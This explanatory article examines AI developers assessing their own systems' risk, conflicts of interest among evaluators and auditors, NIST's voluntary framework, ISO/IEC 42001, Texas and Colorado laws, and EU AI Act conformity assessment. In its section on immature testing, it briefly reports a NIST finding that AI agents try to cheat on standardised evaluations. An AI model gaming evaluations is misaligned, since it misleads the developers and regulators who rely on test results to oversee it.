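# Developer self-assessment of AI risk and conflicts of interest in regulation

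## Who assesses AI risk, and why the assessor's interests matter

In developer self-assessment, a company that builds an artificial intelligence (AI) system judges for itself how dangerous the system is, or whether it meets the law's requirements. Most rules on AI rely on this practice. The company runs the tests, writes up the results and decides on release, and often nobody outside checks its judgement before customers start to use the product. Legislators have a practical reason to rely on the developer, since no one else knows the system as well. But an assessor who stands to gain or lose from the result has a conflict of interest, and the developer's is especially direct because it has the most to gain from a favourable result.

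### The information gap

A developer's staff can search a model's training data, inspect its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), run versions without safeguards, and read the minutes of the meetings that approved its release. Outsiders mostly work through an API, an interface that lets them send the model requests and read its replies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators had only this access in late 2025. (Several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have their own interest in more evaluation.) *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites studies suggesting that testing through an API misses some risks.

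Outsiders cannot test some systems at all. Companies often use their newest models internally before releasing them, and Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know little about how companies decide to do this. AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Fortune that in many cases companies had not put internal safeguards in place (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

A regulator has about as much access to information as any other outsider unless the law gives it more. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, found "systemic opacity in key areas" and listed safety practices and testing before release among the subjects on which the public lacks information. Draft EU rules would close much of this gap for one authority, the European Commission. According to the Future of Life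 Institute (2026), an advocacy group, the draft covers access to model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and everything the developer's own employees can reach. Regulators also need staff who can use such access, and Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep them.

The developer can also usually choose how well its critics are informed, because it decides who gets access to its models and in what form. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews literature documenting that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats.

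### Three kinds of assessor

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of AI auditing in the EU, distinguishes three kinds of assessment. The developer's own staff carry out a first-party assessment. An outside firm hired by the developer carries out a second-party assessment. A third-party assessment comes from an organisation that has no contract with the developer, such as a regulator, a non-profit or a newspaper. Other writers define these terms differently. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), a "second party" can be another team inside the same company, or a customer. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) classes work by hired contractors as self-assessment unless robust safeguards against conflicts of interest apply. Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, accept a paid auditor as a third party if it meets conditions of independence.

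Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, were expanding their work with "third-party" evaluators in autumn 2026. That term can cover many kinds of arrangement. Ziosi and colleagues describe early "external" audits in which the developer picked the assessor, paid it, set the scope, and might have been able to veto publication of a bad result. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that choosing an outside evaluator can be enough to create a conflict of interest, because the developer can choose a lenient one.

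A strict definition also has a drawback, because without a law that compels access, an organisation with no agreement with the developer sees only what the public sees. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is hard to classify. Donations fund it, but it also lists five large developers with which it has piloted risk assessments and which have given it access and tokens (the units in which companies meter use of a model). Nobody hired it in the ordinary sense, but it could not do much of its work without the companies' consent. Readers learn more about an assessor like this by asking who chose it, who paid, who set the scope and who could stop publication than by relying on the label.

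### Evaluation, audit and certification

An evaluation measures some property of a model or system, such as whether it can write code that breaks into a computer. An audit checks a developer's claims and practices against stated criteria. The auditor might ask whether the company ran the tests its policy promised, whether it ran them on the version it released, and whether managers followed the company's rule for approving the release. Answering these questions requires records and interviews as well as access to the model. Certification is a formal statement, usually based on an audit, that a product or organisation meets a standard. Buyers and authorities can rely on it instead of reviewing the evidence themselves. *A Framework for Assurance Audits* holds that even an external audit must end in a definite outcome, such as pass or fail, for others to act on it.

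People outside the field often confuse evaluations with audits. METR once had to correct the impression that it was an auditor, stating in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight. It has since moved closer to auditing by reviewing developers' written risk reports. Brundage and colleagues count one of those reviews among the first audits of a leading AI company, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. A model can do well in an evaluation even if its developer ignores much of its own safety policy, and an audit is of little use if its criteria are weak.

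### Where the conflicts come from

Revenue is the most obvious source of conflicts of interest. Leading developers write safety frameworks that name the capability levels at which they must add safeguards or hold a model back. A company loses money, perhaps a great deal, if it finds that its model has reached such a level, but none if it finds that the model falls just short. The standard cautionary example is from aviation, where Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters on excessive self-certification, under which commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

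Staff equity gives individual employees a financial interest in the company's success. An engineer who holds shares and writes the safety report has a stake in the product that the report might delay. Shares in a private company are hard to sell at short notice, so a former employee may still hold them after joining an auditing firm. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit, but would let other members of the team keep theirs if they disclose them. They reason that so many experts hold such shares that a complete ban might leave too few auditors.

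Deadlines also matter, because managers want the safety team to finish when a rival is about to launch, and the team may narrow its tests or sign off early. A company that spends two more months on testing bears the whole cost of the delay and may lose customers to its competitors. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) covered an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Competition could explain this, though a company may also drop a protocol because it did not work.

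Hired assessors have a different conflict of interest, because they want to be hired again. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out minimum conditions for an independent evaluator, including full editorial control and no payment that depends on the result. But an evaluator paid a flat fee can still hope for repeat business. Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. A firm with clients of equal size needs at least seven to stay below 15 per cent, and few companies work at the frontier of AI. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a small number of large clients. Even an evaluator that charges nothing may soften a finding if it fears that the developer will not give it access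 again.

People also move between evaluators and developers. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has published a standard called AEF-1, which has a checklist question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the question misses recent jobs and pending offers. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic for METR in November 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist entry on simultaneous employment was still "No". METR disclosed the talks on its own disclosures page, which is Bak-Coleman's source, and AEF-1 did not require a different answer. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

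An assessor's interest can also favour a bad result. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in the AI research company Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman uses the case to show that AEF-1 requires disclosure of a competitor's stake but does not expressly forbid a competitor's control, and acknowledges that the public record does not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also describes political and ideological conflicts, which can affect an evaluator or a government with no financial stake.

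### False assessments and motivated ones

A conflict of interest can usually bias a risk assessment without leading the assessor to lie. An assessment is deliberately false if the assessor knows that a statement in it is untrue, for example because they invented a test result or concealed a model. A motivated assessment can be biased by the assessor's earlier choices even if every sentence in it is true.

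These choices are easiest to make in testing. An evaluator can give the model fewer attempts, less computing time or poorer tools than real users will have, and then correctly report that it failed. Ziosi and colleagues list all three as common weaknesses of current tests, but do not say that developers intend them.

Developers have even more discretion over risk thresholds. In US aviation, the regulator requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. AI developers mostly choose their own limits, and express them as model capabilities instead of as the probability and severity of harm. Many also judge "marginal risk", the risk a model adds relative to some baseline, and choose the baseline themselves, which might be the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. If a company accepts any new model that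 is at most 5 per cent riskier than the last, it could release ten in a row that are each 4 per cent riskier than the one before, and the tenth would be 48 per cent riskier than the model that preceded the series.

A developer can influence the result of its own assessment by choosing how to define the risk. Company frameworks concentrate on dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and pay less systematic attention to how a model's tools and setting lead to harm. A developer can therefore report low risk in every category it assesses and still omit the one where the serious risk lies. Where a law sorts systems into classes, a developer may be able to describe its product so that it falls into a less strictly regulated class.

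In May 2026, METR reviewed the section on AI research and development in an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model, and METR found problems with the survey's sample size, its wording and the coarseness of its questions. Such faults can occur without anyone lying. An outsider can hardly tell whether they come from bias, haste or inexperience, and whoever wrote the survey may not know either. Research on financial auditors has long examined unconscious bias in professional judgement, and *Key Institutional Considerations* calls for similar work on people who evaluate AI.

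The choice of remedy depends on whether a developer is lying or sincerely mistaken. A fine for false statements deters liars but does nothing about an engineer who sincerely believes in a weak test. Outside scrutiny can catch honest mistakes more easily than deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues expect that an audit lasting some months, in which auditors gather their own evidence, could catch a company that reports only its favourable results. Ruling out determined concealment would take much deeper and continuous access, which they thought was not yet feasible in January 2026.

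### Five answers

Policymakers and researchers have proposed five main answers to the question of who should assess AI risk. Voluntary frameworks, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leave assessment to developers and provide guidance on doing it well. The EU AI Act also lets developers assess most high-risk systems themselves, but makes this a legal duty. Rules for the most capable models, including California's, rely on developers publishing their conclusions so that outsiders can criticise them. Supporters of independent auditors want specialists to check developers' claims against confidential evidence. Others would give the work to government testers, or to insurers, who lose money when they underestimate a risk. Proposals often combine these approaches. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, keeps assessment with internal teams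 and brings in third parties "where appropriate", while Bommasani and colleagues would combine published information with independent checks.

People disagree about whether anyone outside the company can learn enough about a model to judge it as fast as developers release new ones. They also disagree about who should choose and pay the assessor if outsiders can do this. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes that companies pay for the assessment but not choose the assessor. Other disagreements are about who should write the criteria, whether bad publicity is enough to discipline a developer, and whether any authority could detect a false assessment and penalize the developer for it.

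## The case for voluntary frameworks: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework

NIST is a US federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance but does not regulate AI companies. In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed it to produce a resource for managing AI risk, and on 26 January 2023 it released version 1.0 of the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes a consultation that included three workshops and public comments on two drafts. The framework is for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI, so it applies to a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool as well as to the tool's developer. The framework is voluntary, and a company that uses it assesses its own systems and decides what to do about the results.

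### Why supporters want guidance instead of rules

The risk of an AI system depends heavily on how people use it. NIST attributes AI risk to how a system's technical features interact with its surroundings, including who operates it and which other AI systems it works with. A model that summarises documents may be harmless in a marketing department but dangerous in a hospital, where a doctor might rely on its summary of a patient's drug allergies. A single legal test for both uses would probably be too strict for one or too lax for the other, whereas an organisation familiar with the use can choose a test that fits.

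The science of measuring AI risk is also young. A rule with a numerical limit needs a test that gives roughly the same result whoever runs it, and few such tests exist for AI. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) reported that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models withstand attackers who adapt their methods, and that AI agents try to cheat on standardised evaluations. At the time, it was still collecting comments on draft guidelines for automated evaluations. If a legislature had set a pass mark on one of those security benchmarks in 2023, it might have given the public false assurance.

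Guidance is easier to update than a statute. NIST calls the framework a "living document", and in July 2024 it added advice on generative AI without a vote in Congress. Supporters also expect companies to adopt a framework they can tailor to their needs. A start-up with ten employees can begin with a few parts of the framework and add more as it grows, while a fixed legal duty might lead it to produce paperwork without changing the product. Employees may also record bad results more frankly if the record cannot lead to a fine.

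Some of these arguments give little support to developer self-assessment. If risk depends on use, the deployer will often know more about it than the developer. And if tests are immature, a developer has more freedom to pick one its product will pass, which is a reason for someone else to check the choice.

### The four functions

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides risk management into four functions, each with categories and subcategories. Saxton's *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (2026), a cross-reference between the framework and another set of controls, counts 72 subcategories. One function, Govern, applies across the organisation, while the other three apply to particular systems at particular stages.

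| Function | Subject | Examples of subcategories, in paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies and accountability | 1.1: understand, manage and document legal requirements. 1.3: match the amount of risk management to the organisation's risk tolerance. 2.3: executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. |
| Map | Purpose, setting and possible effects | 1.1: document the intended purposes and settings of use. 1.5: determine and document the organisation's risk tolerance. |
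| Measure | Tests and metrics | 1.1: choose metrics for the most significant risks, and document the risks that nobody will measure. 1.3: involve people who did not build the system. 2.6: show that the remaining risk does not exceed the risk tolerance. |
| Manage | Decisions and responses | 1.1: decide whether development or deployment should proceed. 1.3: plan how to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept the main risks. 2.4: make someone responsible for switching off a system that misbehaves. |

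Suppose a company is developing a tool that ranks job applicants. In the Map stage, its staff record that employers will use the tool to draw up shortlists, and they identify groups of applicants whom it might disadvantage. They also decide how large a difference in shortlisting rates between groups the company will tolerate. They then run the tool on past applications to measure the difference, and managers decide whether to release the tool, change it or drop it. If the company has set its limit at 5 percentage points and the test finds a difference of 7, the tool fails. A competitor with a limit of 10 points could release an identical tool, and both companies would have followed the framework. (Discrimination law would still apply to both.)

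NIST says the actions in the Core "do not constitute a checklist" and need not follow a fixed order. Organisations may also use only some of the subcategories.

### The Playbook and the profiles

A companion document, the Playbook, suggests ways to carry out each subcategory, and some of its suggestions could limit motivated assessment. Under Measure, NIST suggests that organisations document how they selected their metrics and include those they considered but did not use. A developer that followed this advice could not drop unfavourable metrics without leaving a record. On the decision to proceed, NIST's *Manage* notes that AI may not be the right solution to a problem, and describes formally weighing a system's risks against its benefits as standard practice. Records like these would be valuable to an outside reviewer, but the framework gives outsiders no right to see them.

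A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting, application or technology. NIST says the adaptation depends on the user's own requirements, risk tolerance and resources. The best-known example is the Generative AI Profile of July 2024, which covers systems that produce text, images and other content. It describes twelve risks, including confabulation (a model's confident but false statements) and help with making chemical or biological weapons, and proposes actions for managing them. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, the agency's overview of the project, presents these actions as options that organisations can choose from to suit their own goals and priorities.

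### What the framework says about independent review

NIST was aware of the developer's conflict of interest. The framework's introduction to the Measure function says that independent review can make testing more effective and reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. Measure 1.3 provides for regular assessments involving "internal experts who did not serve as front-line developers" and/or "independent assessors".

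Because of the words "and/or", a company can meet Measure 1.3 without bringing in anyone from outside. The assessor could be an engineer from another team who holds shares in the company and answers to the same chief executive. Such a review still has some value, since people tend to judge their own work generously and a colleague may notice what the builders missed. But it doesn't reduce the company's financial interest in a favourable result.

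An early draft tied independence more closely to the release decision than version 1.0 does. BSA, a trade association of software companies, quoted the draft in its comments to NIST. In a Map subcategory on whether a system's benefits outweighed its risks, the draft said that "ideally" an independent third party, or experts who had not been front-line developers, would make this evaluation, so it still allowed insiders to do it. In version 1.0, Measure 1.3 applies to the assessment of metrics and controls, while Manage 1.1, which covers the decision to proceed, does not specify who should make it. BSA had asked NIST to give independent layers of review more prominence in the Govern function, so at least one industry body saw internal separation as compatible with its members' interests.

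### What NIST left out on purpose

The framework does not set an acceptable level of risk, leaving that to each organisation or to existing law in its sector. It also requires no particular document, so two companies that follow it may have records that nobody can compare. NIST does not certify users, so a company's statement that it "follows the AI RMF" is itself a self-assessment. If the statement is false, NIST cannot penalise the company, although a customer or a consumer-protection authority might be able to act.

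Supporters see these omissions as necessary. They argue that a single risk tolerance for banks, hospitals and video-game studios would be wrong for most of them, and that a penalty would turn the framework into the kind of fixed rule they want to avoid. The EU AI Act requires several tasks that NIST only recommends. The framework gives a method and a shared vocabulary to developers that already want to manage their risks, but does little to constrain a developer that wants a favourable assessment.

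### ISO/IEC 42001, a standard with a certificate

Organisations that want outside confirmation can turn to ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, not for how well its models perform. The organisation first decides which of its activities the management system will cover. It sets a policy, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and selects controls, giving reasons for any it omits from the standard's list. It must also carry out internal audits, have senior management review the results, and correct any problems.

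An outside certification body then examines the documents and checks whether staff follow them. If it issues a certificate, it normally returns every year for a shorter audit. RockCyber, a consultancy, advises companies to start with NIST's framework and add ISO/IEC 42001 later if they want a system that an auditor can certify, because work done for one carries over to the other.

A certificate is evidence that a company has a process for managing risk and uses it. It does not show that a particular model is safe, because the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and may have left some products out of the audit. The company also chooses and pays the certification body, which therefore has the same conflict of interest as other hired assessors.

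### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

Voluntary guidance can become binding through a contract. A hospital that buys an AI tool can require the seller to follow the AI RMF or hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and can sue if the seller breaks the promise. When a government agency puts the same condition in its purchasing rules, every company that wants the agency's business has to meet it. A claimant in a negligence case may also cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, expects that a related NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity could become a de facto benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs, though no court has to accept it as one.

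Legislatures can go further and make following a framework a defence under a statute. The reasoning is that a company that looks for its own violations creates evidence against itself, so without some protection the company may be safer not looking.

Texas has such a defence. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage self-harm. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and penalties run from $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that the company cannot cure. If a licensed person or company is found in violation and the attorney general recommends it, the state agency that issued the licence can also revoke it, impose a penalty of up to $100,000 or apply other sanctions. A company is not liable if it discovers the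 violation through an internal review process and substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. It is also not liable, even without following a framework, if it discovers the violation through testing or feedback from others. The defence does not require the company to fix the problem, but a separate provision gives companies 60 days to do so before the attorney general can sue.

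"Substantially complies" is hard to define for a document that NIST wrote as a set of suggestions. The company will judge its own compliance first, and the attorney general or a court will consider the question only once a dispute has begun. The defence may also matter less than it seems, because the main prohibitions on private developers depend on intent. A developer that was merely careless about discrimination has probably not broken this law.

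Colorado planned to give NIST's framework a larger role. Its AI Act of 2024 covered high-risk systems, which played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. The bill required deployers to run a risk-management programme that was reasonable in light of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). NIST's guidance would therefore have helped define a legal duty as well as a defence. The defence was stricter than the one in Texas, since a company had to discover the violation, cure it, otherwise comply with a recognised framework, and prove all of this to the attorney general. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official summary of the act, confirms that the final version kept the defence.

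Those duties never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but criticised its "complex compliance regime" and wanted changes. In August 2025 legislators moved the start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in April 2026 to block the act, and the attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a law replacing the act before it could take effect, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) confirmed.

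The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the risk-management programmes and impact assessments, and with them the defence for following a framework. Deployers must instead tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain the system's role and, where commercially reasonable, offer a human review. Developers must describe to deployers the product's intended uses, known limitations and known harmful uses. A developer is liable for discrimination under the new law only to the extent that the deployer used the product in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed or otherwise provided for. The developer's own account of its product therefore helps set the limits of its liability, though it cannot use the documentation to disclaim a use it advertises.

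The replacement is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that xAI's suit could still delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). The federal court had barred the attorney general from enforcing either act over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction.

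Supporters of voluntary guidance can point out that companies have been able to use NIST's framework since 2023, while Colorado's act never protected anyone. But the act failed because companies objected to the burden and the governor shared some of their concerns, not because technology had overtaken it.

### The revision of version 1.0

The White House's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 instructed NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In its March 2026 briefing, NIST listed the revised framework among its upcoming work. Saxton was still working from version 1.0 on 10 November 2026.

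NIST has meanwhile started two other projects that leave assessment to the organisation that builds or uses the system. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note, an early outline, for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which will point operators to risk-management practices to consider. In August it published a draft method for organisations that want to build their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) gave 6 October as the deadline for comments.

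The revision shows that a government can quickly change voluntary guidance for political as well as technical reasons. A developer could still test its model for misinformation after the deletions, but the framework would no longer prompt it to. The changes could also affect state law. Texas ties part of its defence to the "most recent version" of the Generative AI Profile, which currently covers false information and harmful bias. The White House instruction mentions only the main framework, but if NIST revises the profile to match, the conditions for the Texas defence will change without a vote by the state legislature.

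## The case for self-assessment under binding law: high-risk systems in the EU AI Act

Unlike NIST's framework, the EU AI Act legally requires developers to follow set steps when they assess their own systems, and it lets public authorities inspect the records afterwards. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as tools for hiring or credit scoring, which must meet legal requirements before developers may sell them. Developers show that a system meets these requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment, which they carry out alone for most high-risk systems.

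### Manufacturer self-declaration in EU product law

The arrangement comes from EU law on ordinary products. A toaster sold in Europe carries the letters CE, but no authority has approved it. The manufacturer checks the toaster against EU safety requirements, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration that the product complies and attaches the CE mark itself. If the toaster turns out to be dangerous, the authorities can demand the file, order the product off the market and penalise the manufacturer.

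European legislators adopted this approach in the 1980s. Until then, they had tried to write detailed technical specifications into law, one type of product at a time, and every member state had to agree to each text. Under the "new approach" of 1985, laws state only the essential requirements, and standards bodies work out the details. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard, a European technical standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to comply.

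A 1993 decision, replaced by another in 2008, added a set of assessment procedures called modules. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, a 2026 paper by Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues at Germany's accreditation body, which assesses certifiers, describes the eight current modules, lettered A to H. Under Module A, the manufacturer does the whole assessment itself, while under Module H1, a variant of H, an outside body assesses the manufacturer's quality system and the product's design. Legislators choose the modules for each type of product and generally require more outside involvement for more dangerous products.

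Self-declaration lets a company sell a product as soon as it has finished its own checks. It also keeps responsibility with the manufacturer, which has no certifier to blame. But it suits toasters partly because their failures are easy to notice. A shock or a fire leads to a complaint, and investigators can trace it to the product. A rejected job applicant can rarely tell whether the software that ranked her was unfair, because she does not see how it ranked anyone else.

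### The argument for extending it to AI

The European Commission, which proposed the Act in April 2021, argued that internal checks before sale, combined with strong enforcement afterwards, "could be an effective and reasonable solution" for most sensitive uses of AI. It reasoned that AI regulation was at an early stage, the industry was changing quickly, and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. The Commission also wanted to limit the burden on notified bodies, the independent organisations that EU states designate to assess products, which would need time to build capacity. Requiring outside certification from the start might have delayed safe products as well as dangerous ones.

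The legislators kept this reasoning in recital 125 of the Act's explanatory preamble. *Article 43 Conformity Assessment*, an annotated text by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reproduces the recital. It cites the "current experience" of professional product-safety certifiers and the different nature of the risks from AI, and concludes that the law should limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". For example, an engineer who can test a lift's brakes may have no method for deciding whether a hiring tool treats women fairly.

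The developer may not have such a method either, so the recital gives a better reason for postponing outside assessment than for trusting the developer's own. Under Article 43(6), the Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to the sensitive uses that developers now assess themselves, taking into account how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The provision sets no date for doing so.

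### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

A developer first has to decide whether its system is high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that must undergo third-party assessment under certain EU product laws. Many medical devices meet this test. Other systems are high-risk because Annex III lists their use. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the text as adopted, groups these uses into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes.

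A system's classification depends on its purpose, which the developer decides. Under the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, companies start from the intended purpose "as specified by the provider" (the EU's term for the developer). But *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the definition of intended purpose covers promotional and sales material as well as instructions. A company that advertises a tool to recruiters therefore cannot escape the rules by telling users in the manual not to use it for recruitment.

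Even a system with a use on the Annex III list escapes the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online text of the provision, gives four conditions, any one of which is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
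- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The Article 6(3) exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate things such as work performance or reliability.

No authority approves the exemption in advance. The developer writes down its reasoning before selling the system, registers the system in an EU database, and gives the written reasoning to a national authority if asked.

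Software that converts CVs into a uniform layout would probably qualify, because that is a narrow procedural task. A tool that ranks applicants would not, because ranking means evaluating them. A tool that writes a three-line summary of each CV for a recruiter, who then draws up the shortlist, is harder to classify. The developer can describe this as preparatory work. But if the recruiter reads only the summaries, an applicant could lose the job because the tool left out a qualification, and choosing what to include may itself amount to evaluating the applicant. If the developer settles the doubt in its own favour, it avoids almost all the cost of compliance.

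Official examples would reduce the number of doubtful cases. The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to provide them, but the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were still a draft in July, with a public consultation open until the 23rd.

A customer can also take over the developer's legal role. A company that adapts a general chatbot to screen job applicants becomes the developer of a high-risk system and has to assess it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, specifies that the original developer must give such a company technical documentation, an account of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original developer does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so it can leave the assessment to a company that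 knows much less about the system.

### Managing the risks

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires the developer of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The developer must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the intended use. It estimates and evaluates the risks that may arise from that use and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, and takes account of what it learns once customers have the system. It removes or reduces risks through design where it can, adds controls for those it cannot eliminate, and gives deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

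The developer must also test the system before sale, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand. In the earlier example of a tool that ranks job applicants, if the developer had set a 5-point limit on the difference in shortlisting rates and then found a 7-point difference, it could not raise the limit to 10 so that the tool passed.

It could, however, have chosen 10 at the outset. The thresholds must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", and the remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", but Article 9 gives no figure and does not specify who decides. For most Annex III systems, the developer decides before sale. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, had urged legislators to turn the proposal's vague concepts into verifiable criteria. A harmonised standard could provide some of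 these criteria by specifying how to measure a risk or set a limit.

Article 9 also covers only risks that the developer can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying technical information. This limit makes sense because developers cannot control how every employer runs its recruitment. But a developer can also use it to argue that a problem is its customers' responsibility.

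### The technical file and the quality system

Before sale, the developer must compile technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, and must keep it for ten years after the system goes on the market. Annex IV requires the documentation to describe at least the system's purpose, architecture, training data, human oversight arrangements, cybersecurity measures, risk management system, and plan for monitoring after sale. It must also list the harmonised standards the developer applied, or explain how the system meets the requirements without them.

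Several items in Annex IV make it harder for a developer to get a favourable result by testing selectively. The developer must explain its main design choices and why its performance metrics are appropriate, and report accuracy for the specific groups on whom it intends the system to be used. The file must also contain test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. If a developer ran five tests for bias and kept only the best report, its file would be incomplete, and an authority that discovered the other four could act on the omission alone.

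The file is not public, and under internal control the developer does not send it to anyone before sale. Authorities see it if they ask.

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures covering design control, testing, data management, risk management, incident reporting and record-keeping. The company must set out which managers and staff are responsible for each of these. This could prevent the common failure of everyone assuming that someone else has checked the system. But Article 17 does not require the people who judge compliance to be separate from the people who built the product, or from those whose bonuses depend on its launch. NIST's framework at least recommends assessors who were not front-line developers.

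### The three checks of internal control

With the system and its paperwork ready, the developer carries out the conformity assessment itself, a procedure that the Act calls internal control. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, from a website that reproduces the Act, gives it in a few sentences. The developer makes three checks:

1. It verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
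2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the Act's requirements, which cover risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, information for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
3. It verifies that the design and development process, and the monitoring after sale, are consistent with the documentation.

A careful company can find real faults by reviewing its technical documentation under Annex VI. It might discover that engineers retrained the model after the last round of tests, so the documentation describes a different version from the one going on sale. But Annex VI does not require new tests, a separate review team or a report to an authority. If the people who set a lax threshold also do the review, they may correctly conclude that the system met it without asking whether it was strict enough.

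### Declaration, CE mark and registration

*EU AI Act conformity assessment*, a guide for companies, lists three formal steps that remain between a successful assessment and sale. The developer draws up a machine-readable EU declaration of conformity for each system and keeps it for ten years, attaches the CE mark (digitally, if it supplies the system that way), and registers the system in the EU database. In the declaration, the developer assumes responsibility for compliance, so it can't later claim it only expressed an opinion.

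Most of the database is open to the public. The entry for a high-risk system contains a copy of the declaration, the instructions for use, and a short description of the system's purpose, inputs and operating logic. An outsider can learn that a hiring tool exists and that its developer considers it compliant, but cannot see the test results. Police, migration and border-control systems go into a section that only authorities can see, and developers register critical infrastructure systems at national level.

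### Monitoring and incident reports after sale

The Commission's case for internal checks depended on oversight after release, where the developer again acts first. Article 72 requires developers to actively collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, to check whether the systems still comply. The EU originally planned a binding template for developers' monitoring plans, but the 2026 amendments replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to let developers adapt monitoring to their own organisations.

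Article 73 requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The developer must report once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and generally within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer then investigates, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

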